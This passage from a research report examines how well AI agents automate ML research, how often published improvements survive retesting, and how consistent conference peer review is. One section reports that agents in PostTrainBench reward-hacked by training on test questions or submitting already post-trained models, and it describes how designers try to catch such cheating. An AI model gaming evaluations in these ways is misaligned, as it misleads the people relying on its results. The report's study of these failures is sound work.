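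The cause was largely the learning-rate schedule. In the program that saved tokens, the learning rate fell to 2% of its starting value by about minute 27, so the model learned little after that. A ten-minute test ends too early to detect this problem. A lab that adopted the winning program unchanged would have made its longer run worse.

The individual ideas carried over to longer training better than the programs did. Chen and colleagues gave the discoveries from all the searches to an agent that could select, change and combine them. Each attempt trained for an hour, and the goal was low loss. The resulting model reached a loss of 0.911, compared with 0.930 for the starting program with the same number of parameters, and its loss was also lower when both had used the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that short searches can find ideas that remain useful in a run six times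 as long. The model had only 50 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ideas would help a model a hundred times larger.

Agents might do better if they remembered earlier projects, as researchers do. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving five agents a series of related tasks, such as forecasting from different sets of electricity data, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from task to task, and another started each task afresh. Experience helped the agents reach a good solution sooner. Those with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline.

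### Beating a published baseline

Autoresearch agents start from a working recipe and can make progress by adjusting it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) sets a task closer to writing a paper. The researchers took five papers featured prominently at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. An agent then had to devise its own method that beat the strongest older one. The score of the paper's own method served as a human comparison.

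Each run allowed 12 hours on one chip and $10 of model use. That budget is small compared with RE-Bench's, which Garikaparthi and colleagues list as 640 gigabytes of graphics memory and about $123. The agents could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the designers blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

An agent based on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times and beat the strongest older method in one of the 15 runs. In that run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, it also beat the paper's own method on one measure, with 0.589 against 0.463. On the task's other measure, the agent's best result was 0.525, below both the paper's method (0.602) and the older one (0.573). The average of the two measures still favours the agent.

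The way a benchmark reports scores can make failures look close to success. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, which is 91% of what the paper's method achieved. But that was lower than the 86.8% scored by the older method, whose code the agent had from the start.

Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of each withheld method to find out whether it lacked ideas or failed to carry them out. It still did not beat the older methods. In one case it correctly described the idea, which was to train a second model that generates extra practice data, but its code never produced any of the data. Another 12 hours and $10 did not help either, because most runs had stopped improving after about nine hours.

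The agent's ideas also varied little. In more than 20 runs on the forgetting task, every method followed the same template under a different acronym. The instructions encouraged the agent to search the literature for inspiration, but it rarely did. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between occasional successes and typical results. These models all date from 2025, and their successors may do considerably better.

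Zou and colleagues also began with real research code, for eight problems in areas such as privacy and fairness. Agents had three rounds of 100 steps to improve on a standard method, which was the only human comparison. Agents that tried many different ideas tended to do better than agents that kept refining one. The best system, The AI Scientist running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first on four of the eight problems. Claude Code concentrated most on a single line of work, but it also stopped early, completing only 7% of its steps on average, so its poor results are weak evidence against refinement.

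### Against models that people prepared

Companies turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant through further training called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small base model, ten hours on one high-end chip, and a benchmark on which to raise the model's score. The best agent in the original test averaged 23.2%. The companies' own post-trained versions of the models, which provide another human comparison, scored 51.1%.

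*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the company's Codex agent, scored 36.5% against 44.8% for the official version. The weighted average conceals large differences between the seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
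| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Health questions | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended requests | 13.6 | 49.2 |

The agent did best at function calling, which depends heavily on getting the format exactly right, and worst on open-ended requests, which have no fixed answer. The comparison is uneven in both directions because the companies could take far more than ten hours, but the agent could concentrate on one benchmark at a time while the companies were building one assistant for many purposes.

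A person can also take over part of the agent's job. In a test from *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an agent searched for training datasets, and either the agent or a human decided which ones to use. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 45.2% across five subjects, compared with 46.9% after training by the strongest agent and 46.5% after training with human supervision. The two trained models differed more in individual subjects. The agent's choices raised the coding score from 65.0% to 71.9% but lowered mathematics from 65.3% to 61.0%, while the human's choices raised mathematics to 72.5% and barely changed coding. Because an agent still found the candidate datasets for the human, the test compares an agent working alone with a human and an agent working together.

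Anthropic has used the same kind of measurement to track its own models over time, by asking Claude to speed up code that trains a model. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This is a clear sign that the models became better at this task, but it does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times faster. The speed-up depends on how much waste there was in the starting code, and a lab's engineers will already have removed much of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run.

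### When a better score does not mean better research

All of these results are valid only if the score rose because the agent improved the model. *PostTrainBench* found several cases of reward hacking where this was false. Some agents trained their models on the test questions, and some submitted a model that another developer had already post-trained. The higher scores in these cases were not evidence that the agents could do post-training.

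Autoresearch gives agents many opportunities for this. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row against an imperfect score, with nobody watching. A person who checks only the final result may not see which decision made the score unreliable, and later edits will have built on that decision.

A score can also mislead without any cheating, as results from one of Zou and colleagues' tasks show. The task is to protect a model against an attack meant to identify which examples were in its training data. The score is the attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random example from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. The benchmark treats a lower AUC as better, and the top-scoring agent reduced it from 0.811 to 0.175. But an attacker who reversed the ranking would then have an AUC of 1 − 0.175 = 0.825, slightly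 higher than the original 0.811. The safest value is 0.5, and three other agents finished very close to it, but the benchmark counts their scores as worse.

Another task uses coloured images of digits, where the colours that helped in training become misleading in the test. The standard method scored 22.5%, and two agents each scored exactly 50.36%. The usual version of this dataset has only two possible answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. The matching scores suggest that the agents' models may have done this. If so, they improved on the standard method's score but are useless for classifying the images.

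On a third task, the agents had to estimate the average effect of a treatment, and one reported an error of 0.0000. The estimate is a single number, and Zou and colleagues picked the best of three rounds by its score on the test data. With up to 300 attempts, one estimate might match the true value by chance.

Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR summarises ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

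To see how the range can be so wide, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, appears to solve four by cheating, and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon must be longer. Neither treatment is obviously right, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, and the run doesn't show whether it could.

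Designers have found ways to make cheating harder. Qin and colleagues hide the test scores until the agent has chosen its final solution. Chen and colleagues measure every result with their own evaluator and choose the best qualifying program themselves. Garikaparthi and colleagues run a second AI system that reads the logs and looks for changes to the scoring code. They tested it by planting known forms of cheating. These measures help against tricks designers have thought of, but none would have caught the problem with the privacy score, where the agent did what the benchmark required.

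### Who chooses the target

The tests show that agents can often improve a number that someone gives them, sometimes by a lot. They show much less about whether an agent could choose the number. An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the difference. They repeated the search for a small model with three different limits on its loss, using the simplest agent system and 30 experiments each time. The smallest model had 26.5 million parameters with a limit of 1.02 bits per byte, 18.9 million with a limit of 1.05, and only 0.69 million with a limit of 2.0. The last of these scored 1.996, just inside the limit.

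At four bytes per token, a score of 1.05 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 18. At 1.996, the probability is about one in 250. The last search met its objective but produced a model that hardly anyone would want. This happened because a person had set a worse limit, not because the agent had become worse at research, and no one could tell that from the score.

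Benchmark designers also decide which research an agent can attempt. Garikaparthi and colleagues narrowed 1,387 papers to five. They removed surveys, theory and analysis, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed too much computing power. They also required a result that a program could score objectively. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude the research whose success is hardest to measure. A high score on the remaining tasks would be little evidence of how well an agent does the excluded research, which needs other methods of assessment, such as asking experts to judge an agent's answer to an open-ended question.

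*RSI Arena* (2026) leaves more of the choices to the agents. Each agent receives the same base model, with about 30 billion parameters, and is told to train the strongest model it can. The organisers name no benchmark, partly to reduce the incentive for reward hacking, so the agents must choose their own data, training methods and internal tests. The organisers then compare the trained models on benchmarks and ask people to judge them without knowing which agent made which. This tests whether an agent can decide what to measure during training, but the organisers and human judges still decide what makes a model strong.

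The same limit applies to safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic studied automated researchers working to mitigate ten alignment failures, which are cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Once someone has described such a failure and written a reliable test for it, an agent can try to reduce it much as it would reduce a loss, but noticing a new failure that nobody has a test for is a different task.

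## Whether published ideas improve models when retested

Several groups have retested other researchers' published methods against the standard one under equal conditions. If the two criteria usually agreed, most of these methods would still have beaten the standard one, but most of the claimed gains shrank or disappeared. A few ideas held up well enough to become standard parts of language models.

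### How many claims held up

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but few developers used them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt 51 variants in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained each on about 34 billion tokens, with almost the same settings, and compared it with a 223-million-parameter baseline. Only 15 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline. Some of the other 36 had a purpose other than lowering the loss. For example, sharing one set of parameters across all the layers raised the loss but cut the model to less than a third of its size.

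Most of the successful changes were small, such as a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), or they added parameters or slowed the model down. Others were invented in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the software. To check for mistakes in its own versions, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 methods. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct.

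One variant, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automatic search over designs, an early form of automated research. It used about 11% less computation than the baseline and did better on language understanding, but its loss was higher (1.863 against 1.838) and it was much worse at summarising.

A retest of image models had already produced a similar result. Metric learning trains a model to place pictures of the same kind of thing close together, which makes it possible to search for similar pictures. Many papers had proposed new losses and claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) gave 13 losses the same network and the same amount of automatic tuning, and averaged ten runs of each. Their simplest measure was the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour showed the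 same kind of thing. On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss scored 68.1%, higher than any newer loss. The best newer loss beat it by 85.5% to 81.8% on cars and by 76.2% to 73.1% on products, gains far smaller than the claimed doubling.

More recent claims concern optimizers. For years most developers have trained language models with an optimizer called AdamW, and papers proposing a replacement usually claim a speed-up:

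speed-up = tokens AdamW needs / tokens the new optimizer needs

An optimizer's speed-up over AdamW is the number of training tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. Published claims typically range from 1.4 to 2. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. No speed-up exceeded 1.4, and the largest were about 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

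Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the Transformer study with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline average, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

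With 19 comparisons, the chance that at least one worthless modification passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Zhao, Lu and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Two modifications, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed. Even two may be too many, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. When the team ran Softpick three times as well and compared the two sets of runs directly, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference by luck alone) was 0.0053, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026.

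The baseline had also become harder to beat because it already included the activation function SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a model in a stable range. Both had lowered the loss in the 2021 retest, and both are now standard in well-known open models such as Llama. So the two criteria sometimes agree, but a developer who adopted every published improvement would mostly be wasting effort.

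### Weak baselines

Many of the claimed speed-ups came from uneven tuning. Several optimizer papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that correcting the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as many of the new optimizers claimed. The inventors of one rival, Soap, did tune AdamW separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

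Researchers can also take a weak baseline from an earlier paper. Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low scores for older loss functions to a 2016 paper whose code compared only one pair for every two images in a batch. In a batch of 32 images, that would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

Bugs can have the same effect as careless tuning. The code behind Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up, did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate when the text is badly shuffled. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW properly within that code, but with fully shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up on models below 500 million parameters. A conference reviewer working from the paper would have had almost no chance of noticing the bug.

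The researchers who ran the retests disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, because even similar ones need different settings. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, works best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. The two Transformer studies kept the settings fixed. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should not depend on delicate tuning. They did try 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, and its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. That one result is little evidence about the other variants, though, and a lab that tuned them might get more out of published ideas than these two studies suggest.

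### Selective reporting

Researchers also choose which results to report. Most metric learning papers split their data into a training set and a test set, and set nothing aside for choosing between versions of a model. Musgrave and colleagues found that authors checked the test score periodically during training and then published the highest one. This is the winner's curse again, and it affects a new method more than an old one if the old method's score comes from somebody else's paper. Most of the papers also gave no confidence intervals, although the gains over the previous method were often only a few points.

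Authors sometimes do not report a change that improved their results. The code for one 2019 paper keeps the model's normalisation settings frozen during training, which adds 2 points on the bird photographs, according to a comment there. The paper does not mention the freezing, so readers would credit those points to the new method.

### Gains that fade in larger models

Some gains are real on small models but fade as models grow. Muon and Soap had speed-ups of about 1.3 at 130 million parameters and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results, with AdamW averaging 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. These speed-ups are measured in tokens rather than hours, and optimizers like Muon can make each training step take up to 10% longer. A 10% increase would cancel a speed-up of 1.1.

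Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters if the model trained on relatively little text. This forecast may well be wrong, since the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model released in 2025, chose a variant of Muon to train it. In the smaller experiments, speed-ups also tended to grow with the amount of text per parameter. Another 2025 benchmark ranked two other optimizers above Muon, and Wen and colleagues think this was mostly because it used smaller batches. A lab with different hardware might therefore need a different optimizer.

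Zhao, Lu and colleagues retrained 12 of their modifications with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for six of them.

| Modification | At 1.2 billion parameters | At 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| AttnRes | −6.11 | −6.67 |
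| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −18.03 |

HybridNorm, one of the two ideas that had passed the strict test, failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts. It normalises the numbers in part of each layer after the main calculation instead of before it, a design known to become less stable as layers are added. The smaller model had 24 layers and the larger one had 28.

Seven of the promising modifications finished training, and all seven beat the baseline, but their ranking changed. QK-Norm with GeGLU, a combination of two known components, rose from seventh place to first, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Each was run only once and compared with the same baseline run, so an unusually poor baseline run would have made them all look better. But even the smallest gain, 0.93 points, is about three times the noise expected in the difference between two runs, if runs vary as much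 at this size as at the smaller one. The results for the larger models are therefore more encouraging than the paper's title suggests.

### When reviewers turn down useful work

Peer review can also fail by rejecting work that other researchers go on to use. ICLR rejected the Mamba paper in 2024. Mamba is an alternative to the Transformer whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a standard Transformer's grows with the square of the length. *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, a post by river on a forum about peer review, summarises the reviews. One reviewer wanted results on Long Range Arena, a standard set of tasks with long inputs. The paper also lacked a comparison with H3, an earlier model that had inspired Mamba, and relied heavily on how well Mamba predicted text, with few practical tasks such as summarising long documents.

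river lists novelty among the concerns, but describes the complaint mainly as one about evidence: without the missing comparisons, reviewers could not tell whether Mamba beat earlier work. The authors added H3 during the review, and Mamba came out ahead, but the decision stood. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper later that year. This is a second-hand account that mixes the reviews with reactions from social media, so it is a better guide to what the reviewers asked for than to which objection decided the matter.

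Later work supports some of those requests better than others. According to *Never Train from Scratch*, which ICLR published in 2024, the usual comparisons on Long Range Arena grossly overstate the differences between designs because each model starts from random parameters, so a good score there would have proved little. But the reviewers had good reason to ask for evidence on long documents. *LongMamba* (2025), which extends Mamba, reports that models of this family are less accurate than Transformers of similar size on tasks with long inputs.

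RoBERTa shows the difficulty over novelty more clearly. It is a retrained version of BERT, a Google language model that learned by predicting hidden words. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) studied how much BERT's results depended on its training settings and the amount of data. According to Facebook AI's announcement, they changed several key settings and dropped one of BERT's training tasks, and the new model achieved the best results of the time on a widely used benchmark of language understanding. The paper's submission to ICLR 2020 calls the work a replication study and reports that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and that with better training it could match or beat every model published after it.

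A paper like this is hard for reviewers to judge. It does badly on a strict test of novelty because it mostly applies known techniques more carefully. But it produced a better model, and its results suggested that some of the apparent progress since BERT came from comparisons with a weak baseline. Such a paper would have a reasonable case under the current NeurIPS guidelines, which do not require an entirely new method.

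### How often small experiments pick the winner

Labs use small experiments to choose between ideas, but these can also point to the wrong option. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when the choice is between training datasets. They prepared 25 datasets with different sources, ways of removing duplicates and levels of filtering for poor text. They trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, making 1,050 models in total.

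Magnusson and colleagues compared the 25 datasets in all 300 possible pairs. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that gave the better model at 150 million parameters also gave the better model at 1 billion. Guessing would be right half the time. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a small run used about 0.15², or 2%, of the compute of a large one.

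An 80% success rate is useful, but a lab that made ten independent choices this way would get all ten right only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Some of the errors would do little harm, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal datasets still counts as an error. The random seed alone can change which of two such datasets scores higher, since the standard deviation between runs at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points of accuracy for some datasets.

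The reliability of predictions from small models depended heavily on the benchmark. Results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable from runs with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models were hardly better than guessing. Recording the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer often worked better than counting its correct answers, and made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a method that fits a trend through several model sizes and extends it to the largest. This takes more effort than ranking at one size, but none of the versions led to better decisions for the same compute.

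A model with 1 billion parameters is far smaller than a frontier model, and the experiment covers only data. The Tencent results suggest something similar for changes to the model itself, since small runs showed which changes would help but not which would help most.

By these numbers, a lab's small experiments look more reliable than publication as a guide to what will improve a model, but the two kinds of study measure different things. *DataDecide* keeps the code and team fixed and changes only the size of the model, whereas a retest of a published method changes the code, the team and often the tuning. The lab does have an advantage, because its engineers run the baseline themselves in the code that will train the next model. They may still be tempted to tune their own idea more carefully than the method it would replace.

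### Results that pass one test, both or neither

The examples so far can be sorted by whether a result improves a model and whether it would make a good paper.

| | Publishable | Hard to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Improves a model | QK-Norm, a published change that raised average accuracy at both sizes in the Tencent retest | A corrected learning rate for AdamW, a fix for badly shuffled data, a rule that removes duplicate web pages |
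| Does not itself improve a model | A proof about learning-rate schedules, a measurement such as *DataDecide*, a surprising negative result such as the metric learning retest | A change that fails for an obvious reason |

Findings that are hard to publish can still become public as part of larger work. The corrected learning rate for AdamW appeared as one finding in a study of eleven optimizers, and researchers who release a dataset usually describe how they cleaned it. But a single correction would make a very thin paper on its own, even if it halved the cost of training.

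An automated researcher would therefore work on different things depending on the criterion. It would have little reason to look for data-loading bugs if it were rewarded for publishable work, or to run the metric learning retest if it were rewarded only for improving a model. The retest improved nothing directly, but it gave other researchers reason not to build on gains that were not there.

### Ideas that pay off later

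Defenders of novelty can object that retests judge ideas too early. For example, Wen and colleagues trace Muon's approach, which treats a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately, to two optimizers from 2018. Muon appeared in 2024, and Kimi K2 followed a year later. A 2019 retest comparing the 2018 optimizers with AdamW might have found no advantage and missed the value of the approach.

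Retests can also miss ideas that help only under different conditions. AttnRes lost about 6 points in the Tencent experiments, but the Kimi team, which invented it, reports benefits in a much larger model of a different type. Other ideas may help only when combined with something nobody has invented yet, and testing changes one at a time will not reveal them.

This objection is a good reason to keep funding research with no immediate use, but it does not excuse a paper whose claim to double training speed today fails when retested. Muon also does not show how often novel ideas eventually improve models, because looking back from a success leaves out all the ideas from 2018 that led nowhere. Estimating that rate would require following the influence of every paper from one year for a decade, then dividing the credit for each success among the many papers that contributed. Even with such an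 estimate, a developer deciding whether an automated researcher works could not wait six years for each result.

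## Experiments on how reliably reviewers judge papers

One way to test how reliably reviewers judge papers is to send the same paper to two groups that work independently. If one group accepts it and the other rejects it, the decision depended partly on who reviewed it. NeurIPS ran this experiment in 2014 and again, on a larger scale, in 2021.

### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each paper to two separate committees. Each committee had its own area chair and reviewers, usually at least three per paper, and the authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers:

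| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Committee 1 also happened to accept 43 papers, and Committee 2 rejected 21 of those, or 49%. The 25.9% is much lower because it is a share of all the papers both committees reviewed, including the 101 that both rejected.

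*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment. Submissions had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122, and the analysis covers 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of these (23.0%), and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

If two committees each accept a share *a* of papers at random, they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. Each committee in 2021 accepted about 22.7%, so random decisions would have produced 35.1% disagreement, and each committee would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed clearly less often than random ones would have, but their disagreement rate was still closer to 35.1% than to zero.

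The 23.0% may be slightly too low, because it includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews and counts them as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 203 of 764, or 26.6%. However, some authors replied only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which may have pushed the two decisions further apart. This happened with 50 papers, but only two of them were accepted, so the effect was probably small.

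### Why committees disagree about the middle

To find out where the inconsistency came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + strictness of the reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Quality here means whatever the reviewers of a paper agree on. Its variance was 1.28, compared with 0.24 for strictness and 1.27 for individual opinion. Once scores were corrected for strictness, about half of their variation came from opinions the other reviewers did not share.

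These numbers are enough for a simple model of the decision. Suppose three reviewers score a paper and the committee accepts it if their average exceeds a threshold. The individual opinions partly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of √(1.27 / 3), or 0.65 points on the ten-point scale. The chance that two such committees disagree depends on how far the paper's quality is from the threshold:

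| Quality relative to the threshold | Chance that a committee accepts | Chance that two committees disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points below | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 point below | 6% | 12% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point above | 94% | 12% |
| 2 points above | 99.9% | 0.2% |

With an acceptance rate of 23%, the acceptance threshold lies about one point above the average submission. If quality follows a normal distribution, nearly half of all submissions are more than a point below the threshold and only about 4% are more than a point above it. Committees therefore agree on many rejections, but few papers are safe from rejection. This fits Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

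The 2021 experiment gives direct evidence that many disputed papers were near the threshold. Area chairs had marked some decisions that could go the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. They also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's decision in 7%.

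The disagreement was more serious on 24 papers, where each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found a flaw the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. A higher standard would not eliminate the disagreement. The committees selected 29 and 25 papers for special presentation at the conference, and only three were on both lists.

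Real reviewing is probably noisier than the simple model implies. If half of the variation in a single reviewer's score reflected quality, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75, but the measured correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and their scores move closer together, which inflates the model's estimate of how much of the variation reflects quality. From the 2021 correlation, Huang calculates that quality explains only 26% of the variation in one reviewer's score if committees had four reviewers, or 32% if they had three.

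Agreement between reviewers would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would be perfectly consistent. As an outside measure, they counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, citations had almost no correlation with the reviewers' scores (0.05), partly because accepted papers all had fairly good scores, which left little variation to compare. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations.

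### Consistency under today's load

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2021, but nobody has published a new experiment with two committees. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) lists several ways growth adds noise. The chairs had to recruit less experienced reviewers and more first-time area chairs, and some new topics had few qualified experts. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores to end a discussion with the authors while staying silent or critical in private. The chairs still believed their decisions met the standards of earlier years.

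The newest estimate comes from Huang, an independent researcher, who used public scores and decisions from ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang fitted a model that separates quality from reviewer noise and simulated two committees for each paper. With four reviewers each, the committees disagreed on an estimated 24.2% of papers in 2025.

Huang found no reliable trend in disagreement over the nine years, although submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold. With committees fixed at two reviewers, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two thirds of that increase disappeared when the analysis included withdrawn papers. The estimates are probably somewhat low, since for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment the same method gives 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers, compared with the measured 26.6%. Allowing for randomness in the area chairs' decisions raises the estimate to 25.7%. This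 is a recent preprint based on a simulation, so it is weaker evidence than a real second review, but it gives no sign that growth has made peer review collapse.

### When experts rate novelty

A committee's decision combines several judgements, and novelty is the one that most clearly separates publishable novelty from model improvement. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested how experts rate novelty. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, $300 each to write one research idea. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. For a third set, a human chose 49 ideas from the agent's output.

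All the ideas were about prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model. To hide where each idea came from, Si and colleagues used a language model to rewrite all of them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI's ideas from the humans' were right only half the time. In the main study, 79 experts wrote 298 reviews and rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the humans'. The AI's ideas may have been a little less feasible, but the study was too small to establish that.

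The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether these ratings lasted by having 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the humans'. Each researcher chose preferred topics, received an idea at random from one of them, and spent about 100 hours on the experiments and a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews without knowing where each idea came from. The table gives the ideas' average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried them out.

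| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the humans' ideas on all four measures, and ended up lower. However, the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. They are significant on every measure except novelty when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI's early lead disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

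Effectiveness ratings fell because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, while the second group could see the results. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because the researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the central method, so the idea was as new as before. The second group may have recognised earlier work more easily in a full paper, or disappointing results may have made the whole project look less original. In either case, the first ratings depended partly on how the proposal sounded.

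Both studies cover one kind of research and a model from 2024, so newer systems might do better. Of the 66 people who started the follow-up, 43 finished, though only one left because the assigned idea was unworkable. Those who finished averaged 94 hours on the AI's ideas and 113 on the humans', which could have put the AI's ideas at a small disadvantage.

Experts can also rate an idea as novel because they don't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents written by AI, rather than to rate the documents' novelty. They judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from existing work, without acknowledging the source. Automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch this copying.

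With only 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval around the 24% runs from about 14% to 37%. Experts told to look for copying may be quicker to see it, but they could equally have missed sources they didn't know. The 24% doesn't establish that AI systems borrow more than people do, which would require the same search on human proposals. It does show that a novelty rating depends heavily on how hard the reviewer looks for copying, and a conference reviewer with several papers to read may not have time for a long search.

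### The case against AI reviewers

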